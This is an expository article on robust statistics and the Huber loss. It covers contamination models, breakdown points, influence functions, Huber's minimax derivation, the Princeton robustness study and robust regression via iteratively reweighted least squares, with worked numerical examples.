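# Robust regression and the Huber loss: estimating from contaminated data

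## Contaminated data and how robustness is measured

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong. The errors may be accidents, such as a slipped decimal point or a reading from the wrong instrument, or someone may introduce them to distort the estimate, as in the poisoning of training data for machine learning. The field took shape in the 1960s. An example with six numbers is enough to show its basic problem.

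Suppose six people measure the same rod, in centimetres, and report 9.7, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 and 50. The mean is 16.67, which is more than 6 cm from every report. The median, the middle of the sorted list (here halfway between the third and fourth values), is 10.05. If the last person had written 5,000, the mean would be 841.67 and the median would still be 10.05. Without the sixth report, the mean and median would both be 10.0.

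Deleting a bad value before estimating is easy by eye but harder to turn into a rule for a computer. A common rule discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean (with n − 1 as the divisor instead of n). The six reports have a standard deviation of 16.3, so the rule keeps the value 50, which lies only 2.04 standard deviations from the mean. If that value were 5,000, it would still lie 2.04 standard deviations out and be kept, because a bad value increases the standard deviation along with its own distance from the mean. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, adds that several outliers can mask one another, and that mistaken rejections distort the remaining data.

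### Squared error and the pull of a single point

Statisticians call the centre of a distribution its location and its spread its scale. The mean and the median estimate location, and the standard deviation estimates scale. Linear regression lets the location of a response y depend on covariates x. For example, y might be the price of a house and x its floor area and age. The model is y = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + noise, with unknown coefficients β. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals (observed price minus fitted price). If the model contains only a constant, least squares returns the mean.

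This is why the estimate is 16.67. If we estimate the rod's length as 10, the five good reports contribute 0.2 to the sum of squares and the bad one contributes 1,600. Raising the estimate to 16.67 increases the good reports' contribution to 222 but cuts the bad one's to 1,111, so the total falls. Each point in effect pulls the estimate towards itself with a force proportional to its distance, so the force has no upper limit. With absolute errors, every point pulls with the same force however far away it is, and the estimate settles at the median, with as many points above it as below.

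The mean and the median are both M-estimators, values T that minimise a sum of losses Σρ(xᵢ − T). The loss ρ(t) = t² gives the mean, and ρ(t) = |t| gives the median. The loss Peter Huber introduced in 1964 is quadratic near zero and linear further out. The derivative ψ = ρ′ measures how strongly each point pulls on the estimate. In regression, the estimate solves Σψ(rᵢ)xᵢ = 0, where rᵢ is the residual of point i and xᵢ now stands for its covariates. Because the covariates multiply ψ(rᵢ), a point whose covariates lie far from the rest (a leverage point) pulls harder on the fit than other points with the same residual.

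The case for least squares rests on the normal distribution. If the errors are normal, least squares gives the maximum likelihood estimate, and in large samples no asymptotically unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. But Hampel (1973) notes in *Robust Estimation* that Gauss introduced the normal distribution to suit the arithmetic mean.

### Four ways to corrupt a data set

Hampel also collected figures on the share of gross errors in real data: about 10% for engineering data, from under 1% to 20% for industrial data, 8–12% in a spot check of a clinic's medical records, and 5% certain plus 2% suspected errors in routine readings of seismograms. He concluded that 5–10% of the values in a data set are typically wrong. The figures are half a century old and some are hearsay, but they indicate roughly how large a contamination fraction ε (the share of the data that may be wrong) a useful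 method has to withstand.

A theory must also fix what the wrong values may look like. Four models matter for regression, and they run from mild to severe.

Under oblivious contamination, the covariates are correct and the noise in the response comes from the mixture (1 − ε)N(0, σ²) + εQ, where N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and Q is any distribution. The noise must be independent of the covariates. For example, a transmission fault might add a random amount to one in twenty recorded house prices, regardless of the house. Such errors cannot tilt the fit systematically. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the order of the best possible error as σ√(p/n)/(1 − ε) for p covariates and n points. This error tends to zero as n grows, even if most of the responses are corrupt.

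Adaptive contamination of the responses lets Q depend on the covariates. The floor areas and ages are still correct, but some owners of large houses understate their sale prices to save tax, which tilts the fitted line. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the error can still shrink to zero for a fixed ε, though extremely slowly and with an estimator that nobody can compute in practice when p is large.

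Huber contamination affects whole points. Each one comes independently from

P = (1 − ε)F + εQ,

where F is the clean distribution and Q is arbitrary. In regression a point is the pair (x, y), so a bad point may have wrong covariates as well as a wrong response. Imagine a database in which 5% of the records belong to another city, with areas in square feet and prices in another currency. The formula also covers data without covariates, such as the rod lengths, with F centred on 10. Now consistency is lost: an error of order σε remains in the worst case, however large the sample.

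Strong contamination is the most severe of the four models. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define it by an adversary who inspects the complete sample of n points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. For example, an estate agent with access to the database might replace large houses that sold cheaply with fictitious expensive ones. In Huber's model, the adversary cannot see the sample or remove good points.

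Seeing the sample helps an adversary less than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare an adaptive adversary, who sees the data, with an oblivious one, who can make the same kinds of change but must choose them beforehand. ("Oblivious" here refers to not seeing the sample, which is different from independence of the covariates.) They prove that any algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary also withstands the adaptive one if it is run on a random subsample of a larger sample. The larger sample in their theorem grows with the fourth power of the original size and with the logarithm of the number of values a point can take, so the result is of little use when data are scarce. They also show that some tasks require polynomially more data against the adaptive adversary. Being able to remove good points is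 a separate advantage, which their theorem does not eliminate.

### Breakdown, influence, bias and efficiency

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. One bad point is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/6 for the six rod measurements and approaches zero as the sample grows. The median of six numbers can withstand two bad values, because the third and fourth values in the sorted list are still good. Three bad values can move it arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/2. This is the highest possible value for any estimator that moves along with the data when every point shifts by the same amount, because once half the points are bad, nothing in the sample distinguishes the good half. The condition about shifts is needed because an estimator that always returns 7 never breaks down.

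Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the breakdown point to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and its finite-sample version to papers by David Donoho and Huber in 1982 and 1983. For M-estimators of location, the shape of the loss determines the breakdown point. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that it is 1/2 whenever ρ is symmetric and ψ is monotone and bounded, so the median has the same breakdown point as many other estimators. The measure is coarse because it reflects only unlimited damage. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics*, thought an uncritical insistence on breakdown points near 50% "just as foolish" as the uncritical use of procedures with breakdown points below 5%.

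Hampel's influence function looks at the opposite extreme, a vanishingly small contamination. Take the clean distribution F, move a fraction t of its mass to the position x, and divide the resulting change in the estimate T by t:

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t,

where Δₓ is the distribution with all its mass at x. For the mean this works out as x − μ, with μ the mean of F, a straight line without bound. For the median it is +1/(2f(m)) when x lies above the median m and −1/(2f(m)) when x lies below, f(m) being the density of the clean data at m. With standard normal data (mean 0, variance 1) that is ±1.25, wherever x may be. For M-estimators in general the influence function is a multiple of ψ, so a bounded pull means a bounded influence.

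John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, proposed a version for actual samples around 1970, called the sensitivity curve. Its value at a point is n times the change in the estimate when that point is added to n − 1 others. Adding 50 to the five good rod lengths gives 6 × 6.67 = 40 for the mean and 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 for the median. Adding 5,000 instead gives 4,990 for the mean and still 0.3 for the median.

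In practice ε is neither vanishing nor close to one half, and worst-case bias covers the range between. It is the largest distance, over all choices of Q, between the truth and the value on which the estimate settles as the sample grows. For the mean it is infinite at every ε above zero. For the median with standard normal F, the most harmful Q places all its mass far out on one side. The median of the mixture is then the point b at which (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the share of the standard normal distribution below b, and so

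b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

This is 0.07 standard deviations at ε = 5%, 0.14 at 10% and 0.43 at 25%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 50%. For small ε it is close to 1.25ε, which is the contamination fraction times the largest influence a single point can have.

No estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than this. Take two normal distributions with variance 1 whose centres lie 2b apart. They overlap so much that mixing the first with a suitable Q₁ and the second with a suitable Q₂, each with weight ε, produces exactly the same distribution. Even with unlimited data from that mixture, no one can tell which centre is the true one, so any estimate misses one of the two by at least b. This argument recurs throughout the field, and Diakonikolas and Kane use it to show that an error of order ε is unavoidable under Huber contamination. In one dimension, the median achieves that order even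 under strong contamination.

The median protects against contamination, but it is less precise than the mean when the data are clean and normally distributed. Efficiency is the smallest attainable variance divided by the estimator's variance. In large samples, an estimate's variance is the average of its squared influence function, divided by n. For the mean of standard normal data, that average is 1, the smallest possible. The median's influence function has the same size everywhere, and its average square is 1/(4f(0)²) = π/2, or about 1.57, where f is the standard normal density. The median's efficiency is therefore about 64%, and it needs about 157 measurements to match the precision of a mean of 100.

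### Tukey's contaminated samples

Whether that loss of efficiency is acceptable depends on how clean the data are. In a 1960 study of nearly normal data, Tukey mixed the standard normal distribution with a small fraction ε of another normal distribution, which had the same centre and three times the standard deviation, so the contamination was moderate. At ε = 10%, n times the variance of the mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The median's formula also gives 1.80, so the mean is no longer more efficient than the median. Hampel puts the mean's efficiency at this level of contamination at about 70%. A trimmed mean, which drops 6% of the observations at each end and averages the rest, keeps an efficiency above roughly 95% from ε = 0 to ε = 10%.

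The result for scale was more surprising. An alternative to the standard deviation is the mean deviation, the average absolute distance from the mean. On normal data it is only 88% as efficient, as Ronald Fisher stressed in a dispute with the astronomer Arthur Eddington in 1920. Tukey asked how much contamination would make the mean deviation the more efficient of the two. His printed answer was 0.018, but *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) gives the correct value, due to Huber, as 0.0018. An average of two observations in a thousand from the wider distribution is therefore enough, too few to notice by looking at the data. *On the Efficiency of Gini’s Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) reports that most statisticians of the time were surprised. According to Hampel, of the statisticians Tukey had asked, only Fisher expected large effects.

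Tukey had striking examples and several promising substitutes for the mean, but no general theory for choosing among them. Huber supplied one in 1964. He assumed the true distribution could be any mixture of the form (1 − ε)F + εQ and looked for the estimator whose largest variance over these mixtures is smallest. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's article the founding paper of the stability theory of statistical procedures. Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley introduced the breakdown point and the influence function.

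## Huber's 1964 estimator of a location

To combine the mean's efficiency with the median's resistance to bad values, Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, proposed in 1964 a loss that lies between squared and absolute error:

ρ(r) = r²/2 for |r| ≤ k,

ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 for |r| > k.

Here r is the difference between an observation and the estimate, and k is a threshold that the statistician sets. The term −k²/2 makes the two pieces meet at ±k with the same slope, so the loss has no corner. Its derivative is

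ψ(r) = max(−k, min(k, r)).

An observation within k of the estimate T pulls on it in proportion to its distance, as every observation does with the mean. An observation further away pulls with force k, however far out it is. T is the point where the pulls, ψ(xᵢ − T), sum to zero. If every observation is within k of T, T is the mean. As k shrinks towards zero, all observations pull equally hard and T approaches the median.

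Huber also described the estimate T as the mean of adjusted data, in which each observation more than k from T is moved to T + k or T − k, whichever is nearer. This resembles Winsorizing, an older proposal of Tukey's that replaces a fixed number of the largest and smallest values with the nearest remaining values.

### The rod measurements by hand

The threshold should be chosen relative to the spread of the good data. A threshold of 1 is generous for careful measurements of a rod in centimetres but far too tight for house prices in dollars. In practice one therefore solves Σψ((xᵢ − T)/s) = 0 for T, where s is an estimate of scale that bad values cannot inflate arbitrarily. The standard deviation is unsuitable because bad values can inflate it, as they did for the six rod lengths, where it was 16.3 cm.

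The usual choice is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which Hampel calls the precise counterpart of the median. It is the median of the observations' distances from their own median. For the reports 9.7, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 and 50, the median is 10.05 and the distances are 0.35, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 39.95. The third and fourth smallest distances are 0.15 and 0.25, so the MAD is their average, 0.20. In a normal distribution, half of the observations lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so dividing the MAD by 0.6745 (or multiplying it by 1.4826) gives an estimate of the standard deviation, here s = 0.2965.

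With the common threshold k = 1.345, the cap on each pull is 1.345 × 0.2965 = 0.399 cm. The following iteration finds the estimate:

1. Start at the median, T = 10.05. The upper limit is 10.449, so 50 becomes 10.449. The other five values are within the limits. The mean of the adjusted values is 10.075.
2. Around 10.075 the upper limit is 10.474. The new mean is 10.079.
3. Around 10.079 the upper limit is 10.478, and the mean is 10.080. Further steps change nothing in the third decimal.

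Convergence is quick because only one of the six adjusted values depends on T, so each step divides the remaining error by six. T can also be found directly with algebra. The five good values sum to 50.0 and the sixth counts as T + 0.399, so 6T = 50.399 + T and T = 10.08. If the last person had written 5,000, the MAD, the cap and the estimate would be the same. The starting point does not change the estimate either, because the loss is convex. Starting from the mean, 16.67, the iteration also reaches 10.08, though it takes more than twenty steps.

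Without the bad report, both Huber's estimate and the median would be 10.00, so the report has raised them by 0.08 and 0.05 respectively. It has also doubled the MAD from 0.10 to 0.20, which shows that a scale estimate from six numbers is rough. If we hold s at 0.2965 and vary the threshold k, Huber's estimate is 10.05 for k = 0.5, 10.12 for k = 2, and 10.59 for k = 10. From k = 113 upwards, even the value 50 lies within the cap, and the estimate is the mean.

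### A game against nature

Many other losses also limit the pull of a distant point. Huber singled this one out with an argument that Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe as a game. A statistician picks the function ψ. An opponent, "nature", picks the distribution of the errors from the mixtures

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution and H can be any distribution that is symmetric about zero. The statistician then pays nature an amount equal to the variance of the estimate and wants to keep the largest possible payment small.

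For an M-estimator and a symmetric F, n times the variance approaches

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

as the sample grows, with both averages taken over F. The numerator measures how much the pull of a random observation varies. The denominator measures how fast the total pull changes when the estimate moves: the faster it changes, the more firmly the balance holds the estimate in place. The mean has ψ(r) = r and ψ′ = 1, so V is simply the variance of F, and nature can make it as large as it likes by choosing a wide H.

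Huber used this large-sample variance because the exact variance is useless as a criterion. With 20 observations and ε = 10%, there is a tiny probability that nearly the whole sample comes from the contaminating distribution H. If H is far enough out, that rare event alone makes the exact variance of any sensible estimator arbitrarily large.

**Nature moves first.** Suppose the statistician can see F, with density f, before choosing ψ. The best reply is maximum likelihood, which means ψ = −f′/f, and the payment is then 1/I(F), where

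I(F) = ∫ (f′/f)² f dx

is the Fisher information. No other ψ does better. Integration by parts gives E[ψ′] = E[ψ · (−f′/f)], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of this is at most E[ψ²] · I(F), so V(ψ, F) is at least 1/I(F). Nature therefore wants the distribution with the least Fisher information.

The ratio f′/f is the slope of the logarithm of the density, and I(F) is the average of its square. For a normal density the slope is −x, so it gets steeper without limit in the tails. Nature cannot remove good observations, which means that f must be at least (1 − ε)φ everywhere, φ being the normal density. It can only add mass. The best use of that mass is to stop the slope from getting any steeper beyond some point k. A log-density with constant slope is an exponential, which gives

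f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k) e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k.

This is the least favourable distribution, with a normal centre and exponential tails. Its total area has to be 1. The centre contributes (1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1) and the two tails contribute (1 − ε) · 2φ(k)/k, and rearranging gives the equation that ties the threshold to the contamination fraction:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

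Up to an additive constant, the negative logarithm of f₀ is the Huber loss ρ, which is x²/2 in the centre and k|x| − k²/2 in the tails. Maximising the likelihood under f₀ is therefore the same as minimising Σρ(xᵢ − T), so Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for the least favourable distribution.

**The statistician moves first.** In the real problem the statistician commits to a method without knowing F, and nature might exploit that. Let ψ₀ be Huber's function. Its square never exceeds k² and its derivative is never negative, so for every permitted F

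V(ψ₀, F) ≤ [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ₀²] + εk²] / [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ₀′]]²,

where E_Φ is the average over clean normal data. The two sides are equal if H puts all its mass beyond ±k. The least favourable distribution F₀ does exactly this, since f₀ between −k and k is just (1 − ε)φ and leaves no room for contamination. Together with the previous step, this gives

V(ψ₀, F) ≤ V(ψ₀, F₀) ≤ V(ψ, F₀)

for every permitted F and every ψ. Such a pair (ψ₀, F₀) is a saddle point. Nature gains nothing by leaving F₀, the statistician gains nothing by leaving ψ₀, and it makes no difference who moves first. The payment is 1/I(F₀), which works out as 1/[(1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1)]. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, states the theorem more generally, for any symmetric clean density whose logarithm is concave and smooth enough.

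Huber showed that his estimator is the most robust in this sense among all estimators that shift with the data, not only among M-estimators. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, showed that the minimax result also holds for the other two common families, weighted averages of the ordered sample and estimators derived from rank tests.

Huber found the exponential tails surprising, because he had expected much heavier ones. Errors that look plausible do more harm than extreme ones, because a statistician who knew that observations a hundred standard deviations out occurred would recognise and discount them. In the least favourable distribution for ε = 5%, about three fifths of the bad observations lie between 1.4 and 3 standard deviations from the centre, where nobody could separate them from the good ones.

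The solution depends on the definition of "nearly normal". Huber also considered all symmetric distributions whose cumulative distribution function stays within ε of the normal one at every point. This set allows good observations to be missing, so the least favourable distribution differs from the normal in the centre as well as in the tails. Loh shows that ψ then starts as a tangent curve near zero, continues as a straight line and ends flat. Huber's solution held only for ε up to about 0.03, and *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) extended it to larger values. In both problems, ψ has flat ends, which protect against outliers.

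### Choosing the threshold

The equation for k has no closed-form solution, but a few lines of code can solve it numerically. The table lists n times the variance, which would be 1 for the mean of clean data.

| ε | Minimax k | Its worst variance | Its efficiency on clean data | Worst variance with k = 1.345 | Worst variance of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.07 | 98.8% | 1.09 | 1.60 |
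| 5% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 95.5% | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.49 | 92.5% | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 2.05 | 87.8% | 2.15 | 2.45 |

The mean would have an infinite entry in every row. In Tukey's mixture, where 10% of the data come from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation, the mean and the median both have an asymptotic variance of 1.80. Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 has a variance of 1.30, below its guaranteed maximum of 1.50.

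Few people know ε well enough to use the minimax equation, so the common default comes from the clean-data side. On normal data the efficiency of Huber's estimator is

(2Φ(k) − 1)² / E_Φ[ψ²],

and it equals 95% at k = 1.345. One gives up about five observations in a hundred if the data turn out to be perfect, and gets a bound on the damage if they do not. Read backwards through the minimax equation, k = 1.345 is the optimal threshold for ε of about 5.8%, which falls within the 5–10% that Hampel considered typical of real data. The table also shows how little the exact value matters. At ε = 10% the default gives a worst variance of 1.50 where the best possible is 1.49.

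There is a second route to the same estimator, which many statisticians find more convincing because it does not involve a game. In his thesis Hampel asked for the M-estimator with the smallest variance on clean normal data, subject to a ceiling on the influence of any single observation. The answer is again Huber's ψ, with a threshold that depends on the ceiling. UBC's *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, explains the coincidence. Let A be the variance of an M-estimator on clean data (again times n) and γ its largest influence. If ψ never decreases, the worst variance in Huber's game is

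A/(1 − ε) + εγ²/(1 − ε)².

Minimising this sum amounts to minimising A with a penalty on γ, which is Hampel's problem in another form. For k = 1.345 and ε = 10%, the first term is 1.17 and the second 0.33. The notes describe Hampel's problem as having "a deep statistical meaning" and Huber's as "just a nice mathematical elaboration". That seems too harsh on Huber's version, which gives a guarantee for a stated amount of contamination, whereas Hampel's limit on influence describes only the effect of a vanishingly small amount.

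Both derivations assume the scale is known. If a robust estimate such as the MAD replaces it and the data are symmetric, the variance formula still holds in large samples, with the limit of the scale estimate in place of the true scale. The minimax problem with unknown scale is harder, and according to the UBC notes, Bing Li and Ruben Zamar solved it only in 1991.

### One-sided errors

The weakest assumption in the argument is that H is symmetric. Huber made it partly because the problem is otherwise hard to state. If the contamination is asymmetric, the mixture has no centre, and one has to decide what to estimate. He listed several ways to choose, found them all unsatisfactory, and said he would usually take whichever was mathematically most convenient.

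Real errors are often lopsided. The report of 50 for the rod has no counterpart at −30, and people who understate their income for tax purposes are not offset by an equal number who overstate it. Assuming symmetry also leads to a suspicious result. Donoho and Montanari point out that the worst variance in Huber's game is finite for every ε below 1. At ε = 60% it is about 9.5. But no estimator can be trusted once most of the data are bad, and the breakdown point of Huber's is 1/2. The variance stays finite beyond that point only because, under the theory's assumptions, the bad observations must balance each other around the true value. Huber once regarded the absence of a variance breakdown as a notable advantage over some rival estimators.

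Suppose instead that all the bad observations lie far out on the right. In a large sample the estimate settles at a distance b above the truth, where the pull of the good data to the left balances the pull of the bad data to the right:

(1 − ε) E[ψ(Z + b)] = εk,

with Z a standard normal variable. For k = 1.345 this gives a bias of 0.09 standard deviations at ε = 5% and 0.18 at ε = 10%. More data do not reduce it. The random error, by contrast, shrinks with the square root of n, and at ε = 10% the bias overtakes it at about 50 observations.

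The median's worst bias at ε = 10% is smaller, 0.14 standard deviations, and no estimator can guarantee less. The UBC notes prove a related result for single observations. On normal data, the largest influence one observation can have on an M-estimator is the maximum of ψ divided by E[ψ(Z)Z]. Since E[ψ(Z)Z] is at most the maximum of ψ times E|Z|, the largest influence is at least 1/E|Z| = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. The median attains this minimum, while the largest influence for Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 is 1.64.

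Variance is therefore lowest with a threshold above 1 and bias is lowest with a threshold of zero, so the better choice depends on the sample size. With 10% of the data far out on one side, Huber's estimator with the default threshold has a smaller mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) than the median up to roughly 30 observations, and a larger one in larger samples.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, show that confidence intervals that ignore the bias can cover the true value far less often than they should. They generated 10,000 normal samples for each setting, placed the contamination at a single point four standard deviations above the centre, and computed the usual 95% confidence interval around Huber's estimate with threshold 1.345. With 10% contamination, the interval covered the true value in 91% of samples of size 20, 67% of samples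 of size 100 and 39% of samples of size 200. Coverage fell because the intervals got shorter as the sample grew, while the bias remained. With 20% contamination and 200 observations, coverage was 0% to the nearest percent.

Their remedy is to minimise a quantity that contains both errors. If an estimate has bias b and variance v/n, then in large samples the probability that it misses the truth by less than q is

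Φ((q − b)/√(v/n)) + Φ((q + b)/√(v/n)) − 1.

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for q gives an interval T ± q with the right coverage for that b and v. Fraiman and colleagues look for the ψ that minimizes the largest q over all contaminating distributions, symmetric or not. The exact solution is a somewhat complicated curve with four parameters, but in every case they computed, Huber's ψ with the same cut-off point gave the same q to four decimals.

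Huber's loss is therefore still suitable when the errors are asymmetric, but its default threshold is not. At ε = 10% and a confidence level of 95%, the best k is 0.79 for 20 observations, 0.53 for 100 and 0.34 for 500, so the estimator moves towards the median as the sample grows. The honest intervals are also wider than the naive ones. For 100 observations their half-width is 0.36 standard deviations, against an average of about 0.25 for the naive intervals in the simulation. For 500 observations the honest half-width is still 0.24, and it can never fall below 0.14, the median's worst bias. These figures assume a known scale and a known upper limit on ε. The second assumption is harder to meet, and the intervals are needlessly wide for an analyst who expects symmetric errors.

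Two older results also dispense with symmetry. In 1968 Huber fixed the length of an interval around the estimate and considered the probabilities that it misses the true value on the left and on the right. He minimised the larger of the two in the worst case over all contaminating distributions. For normal data the solution was again a Huber estimator, and this time the result was exact for finite samples. Jaeckel let the asymmetric part of the contamination shrink as the sample grew, so that bias and random error remained comparable, and obtained a minimax theorem for the mean squared error. His model suits situations in which larger studies also have cleaner data. If the share of bad data is fixed, the bias eventually dominates the random error as the sample grows.

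### The Princeton study and redescending estimators

Minimax theorems describe the worst case in large samples. Experiments are needed to find out whether the estimators do well on 20 observations from a distribution that was not chosen to be difficult. The largest early experiment took place at Princeton in 1970–71, when Peter Bickel, Huber, Hampel and Tukey spent a year there working on robustness. David Andrews suggested a joint project just before Christmas 1970, and *Robust Estimates of Location* (Andrews, Hampel and four others, 1972) reported the results.

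The group compared 68 estimators of a centre, including the mean, the median, trimmed means, several versions of Huber's estimator, the Hodges–Lehmann estimator (the median of the averages of all pairs of observations), and adaptive methods that first estimate the distribution's shape from the sample. Each estimator had to be computable and had to shift and scale with the data. Huber recalled in 2002 that the group tested them in some 40 situations, each combining an error distribution with a sample size. The distributions ranged from the normal to very heavy-tailed ones. Most runs used 20 observations, and some used 5, 10 or 40.

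Ordinary simulation was too noisy to separate estimators whose variances differ by a few percent. Tukey found a way to reduce this noise for errors of the form X = Y/Z, where Y is normal and independent of Z. The estimator uses only X, but the person running the simulation also knows Z and can calculate part of the variance exactly from normal theory. The group called such tricks Monte Carlo swindles.

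Huber's estimators, trimmed means and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator all did well. They in effect move outlying observations closer to the rest of the sample. According to Hampel, however, they lost efficiency unnecessarily when the data contained very distant outliers. Redescending M-estimators did better on such data. Their ψ rises near zero, levels off and then returns to zero, so a sufficiently distant observation has no influence on the estimate.

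Hampel had designed several of these for the study. In the version called 25A, ψ rises linearly up to 2.5 times the MAD, stays constant up to 4.5 times, then falls linearly to zero at 9.5 times and stays zero beyond that. The six rod lengths have a MAD of 0.20, so ψ is zero for any value more than 1.9 cm from the estimate. The value 50 therefore has no effect on the estimate. The other five lie on the rising part of ψ, so the estimate is their mean, 10.00.

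However, the loss is no longer convex. At T = 50, the sixth report has a residual of zero and the other five are too far away to pull, so 50 is a second solution of the same equation. An algorithm has to start near the right solution, typically at the median, whereas Huber's estimator doesn't require a careful choice of starting point.

A redescending estimator also has its own worst case. Shortly after the study, Tukey proposed the biweight, which became very popular. It has ψ(r) = r(1 − r²/c²)² for |r| < c and zero beyond. Setting c = 4.685 gives 95% efficiency on normal data, the same as Huber's estimator with k = 1.345. If 10% of the observations are bad, split equally between the two sides and very far away, n times the variance is 1.17 for the biweight and 1.50 for Huber's estimator. If the bad observations are instead 2.9 standard deviations from the centre, the biweight's value rises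 to 1.70, while Huber's remains 1.50. Observations at that distance lie on the falling part of the biweight's ψ, where ψ′ is negative, which shrinks the denominator of the variance formula.

This is why a redescending ψ should fall gently. At its steepest, the biweight falls 0.8 times as fast as it rises at zero, and 25A only 0.5 times as fast. In his 2002 recollections, Huber judged the biweight slightly worse than Hampel's curves for this reason, and guessed that it was popular because it looked smoother and simpler. He conceded that a user might never notice the difference.

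The original study omitted the method most people use, which is to delete outliers by a formal rule and average the rest. Bickel, Huber and Hampel ran further simulations in 1972 to include it. When the gross errors were far from the other data, the deletion rules did about as well as the best redescending estimators. When the distribution had only somewhat more mass in its flanks than the normal, the deletion rules did considerably worse than many robust estimators and differed greatly among themselves. These rules give an observation full weight up to some distance and none just beyond it, which works badly when good and bad observations are hard to tell apart.

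Hampel illustrated how the estimators differ in practice with ten numbers that textbooks had long used as an example of normal data. Each number is the difference in extra sleep produced by two drugs. Eight of them lie between 0.8 and 2.4, and the other two are 0.0 and 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the median is 1.30, a version of Huber's estimator gives 1.38, 25A gives 1.29, and the mean without the value 4.6 is 1.24. The mean of all ten is higher than the robust estimates, which differ from one another by less than the data can resolve. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 2.46 for the mean and from 0.87 to 1.79 for the 20% trimmed mean, which makes the second interval about half as long. Tukey similarly concluded from his years of simulation that using a robust method matters much more than which one is used, and that a noticeable difference between the robust and classical answers is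 a reason to think hard about the data.

The Princeton group was more interested in regression than in estimating the centre of a single sample, but chose the simpler problem because it had only until June. Tukey later tried repeatedly to organise a similar study of regression. These attempts failed, partly because the participants could not spend another long period together and partly because regression data are harder to simulate fairly. In a single sample all observations play the same role, whereas in a regression the effect of an error also depends on the observation's covariates.

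## The Huber loss in linear regression

A regression has several coefficients to estimate where a location problem has one centre, but the step from one to the other is short. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀb be the residual of point i under the coefficients b, and let s be an estimate of the residuals' scale. Huber regression picks the b that minimises Σρ(rᵢ/s), so it solves the M-estimator's equation with scaled residuals,

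Σ xᵢ ψ(rᵢ/s) = 0,

one equation per coefficient. Least squares solves the same equations with raw residuals in place of capped ones.

Huber (1973), in *Robust Regression*, defined these estimates and let the number of coefficients p grow with the number of observations n. His approximation, an expansion in powers of p/n, agreed closely with simulations, in most cases down to four observations per coefficient. For a fixed p and a large sample, Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, give the covariance matrix of the estimate as (XᵀX)⁻¹ times E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])², where X is the table of covariates. The second factor is the same as in the variance of the location estimate, so k = 1.345 again reduces efficiency by 5% on normal data. They warn that the standard errors are unreliable in small samples.

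### Iteratively reweighted least squares

The equations have no closed-form solution, because b determines which residuals exceed the cap. But each capped residual equals the raw residual times a weight:

w(u) = ψ(u)/u = 1 for |u| ≤ k, and k/|u| for |u| > k,

where u = r/s. With the weights held fixed, the equations become Σwᵢxᵢrᵢ = 0, which is weighted least squares and has an exact solution. The usual algorithm alternates between the two:

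1. Fit the model by ordinary least squares.
2. Compute the residuals and set s to the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745.
3. Compute the weights wᵢ = w(rᵢ/s).
4. Solve the weighted problem, b = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy, where W has the weights on its diagonal.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the coefficients stop changing.

This method is called iteratively reweighted least squares. *Robust regression using iteratively reweighted least-squares* (1977) reviewed several ways to compute robust regressions, focused on this one and described a subroutine library for it. It remains the standard method in statistical software. According to R Documentation's *Robust Fitting of Linear Models*, the R function by default starts from least squares, uses k = 1.345 and stops after at most 20 rounds.

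Suppose we fit a line through the origin to five clean points, (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and a sixth that was measured as (3, 3) but recorded as (3, 30) because of a misplaced decimal point. The true slope is 1, and we set s = 1 and k = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Least squares gives a slope of 2.27. The bad point then has a residual of 23.2 and gets a weight of 0.043, and the next three slopes are 1.285, 1.067 and 1.055. At the exact solution b, the upward pull of the bad point equals the downward pull of the clean points. The upward pull is 3 × 1, the bad point's covariate times the cap. The downward pull is 55(b − 1), since the clean points' squared covariates sum to 55. So b = 1 + 3/55 = 1.0545, and it would be the same if the recorded point were (3, 3000).

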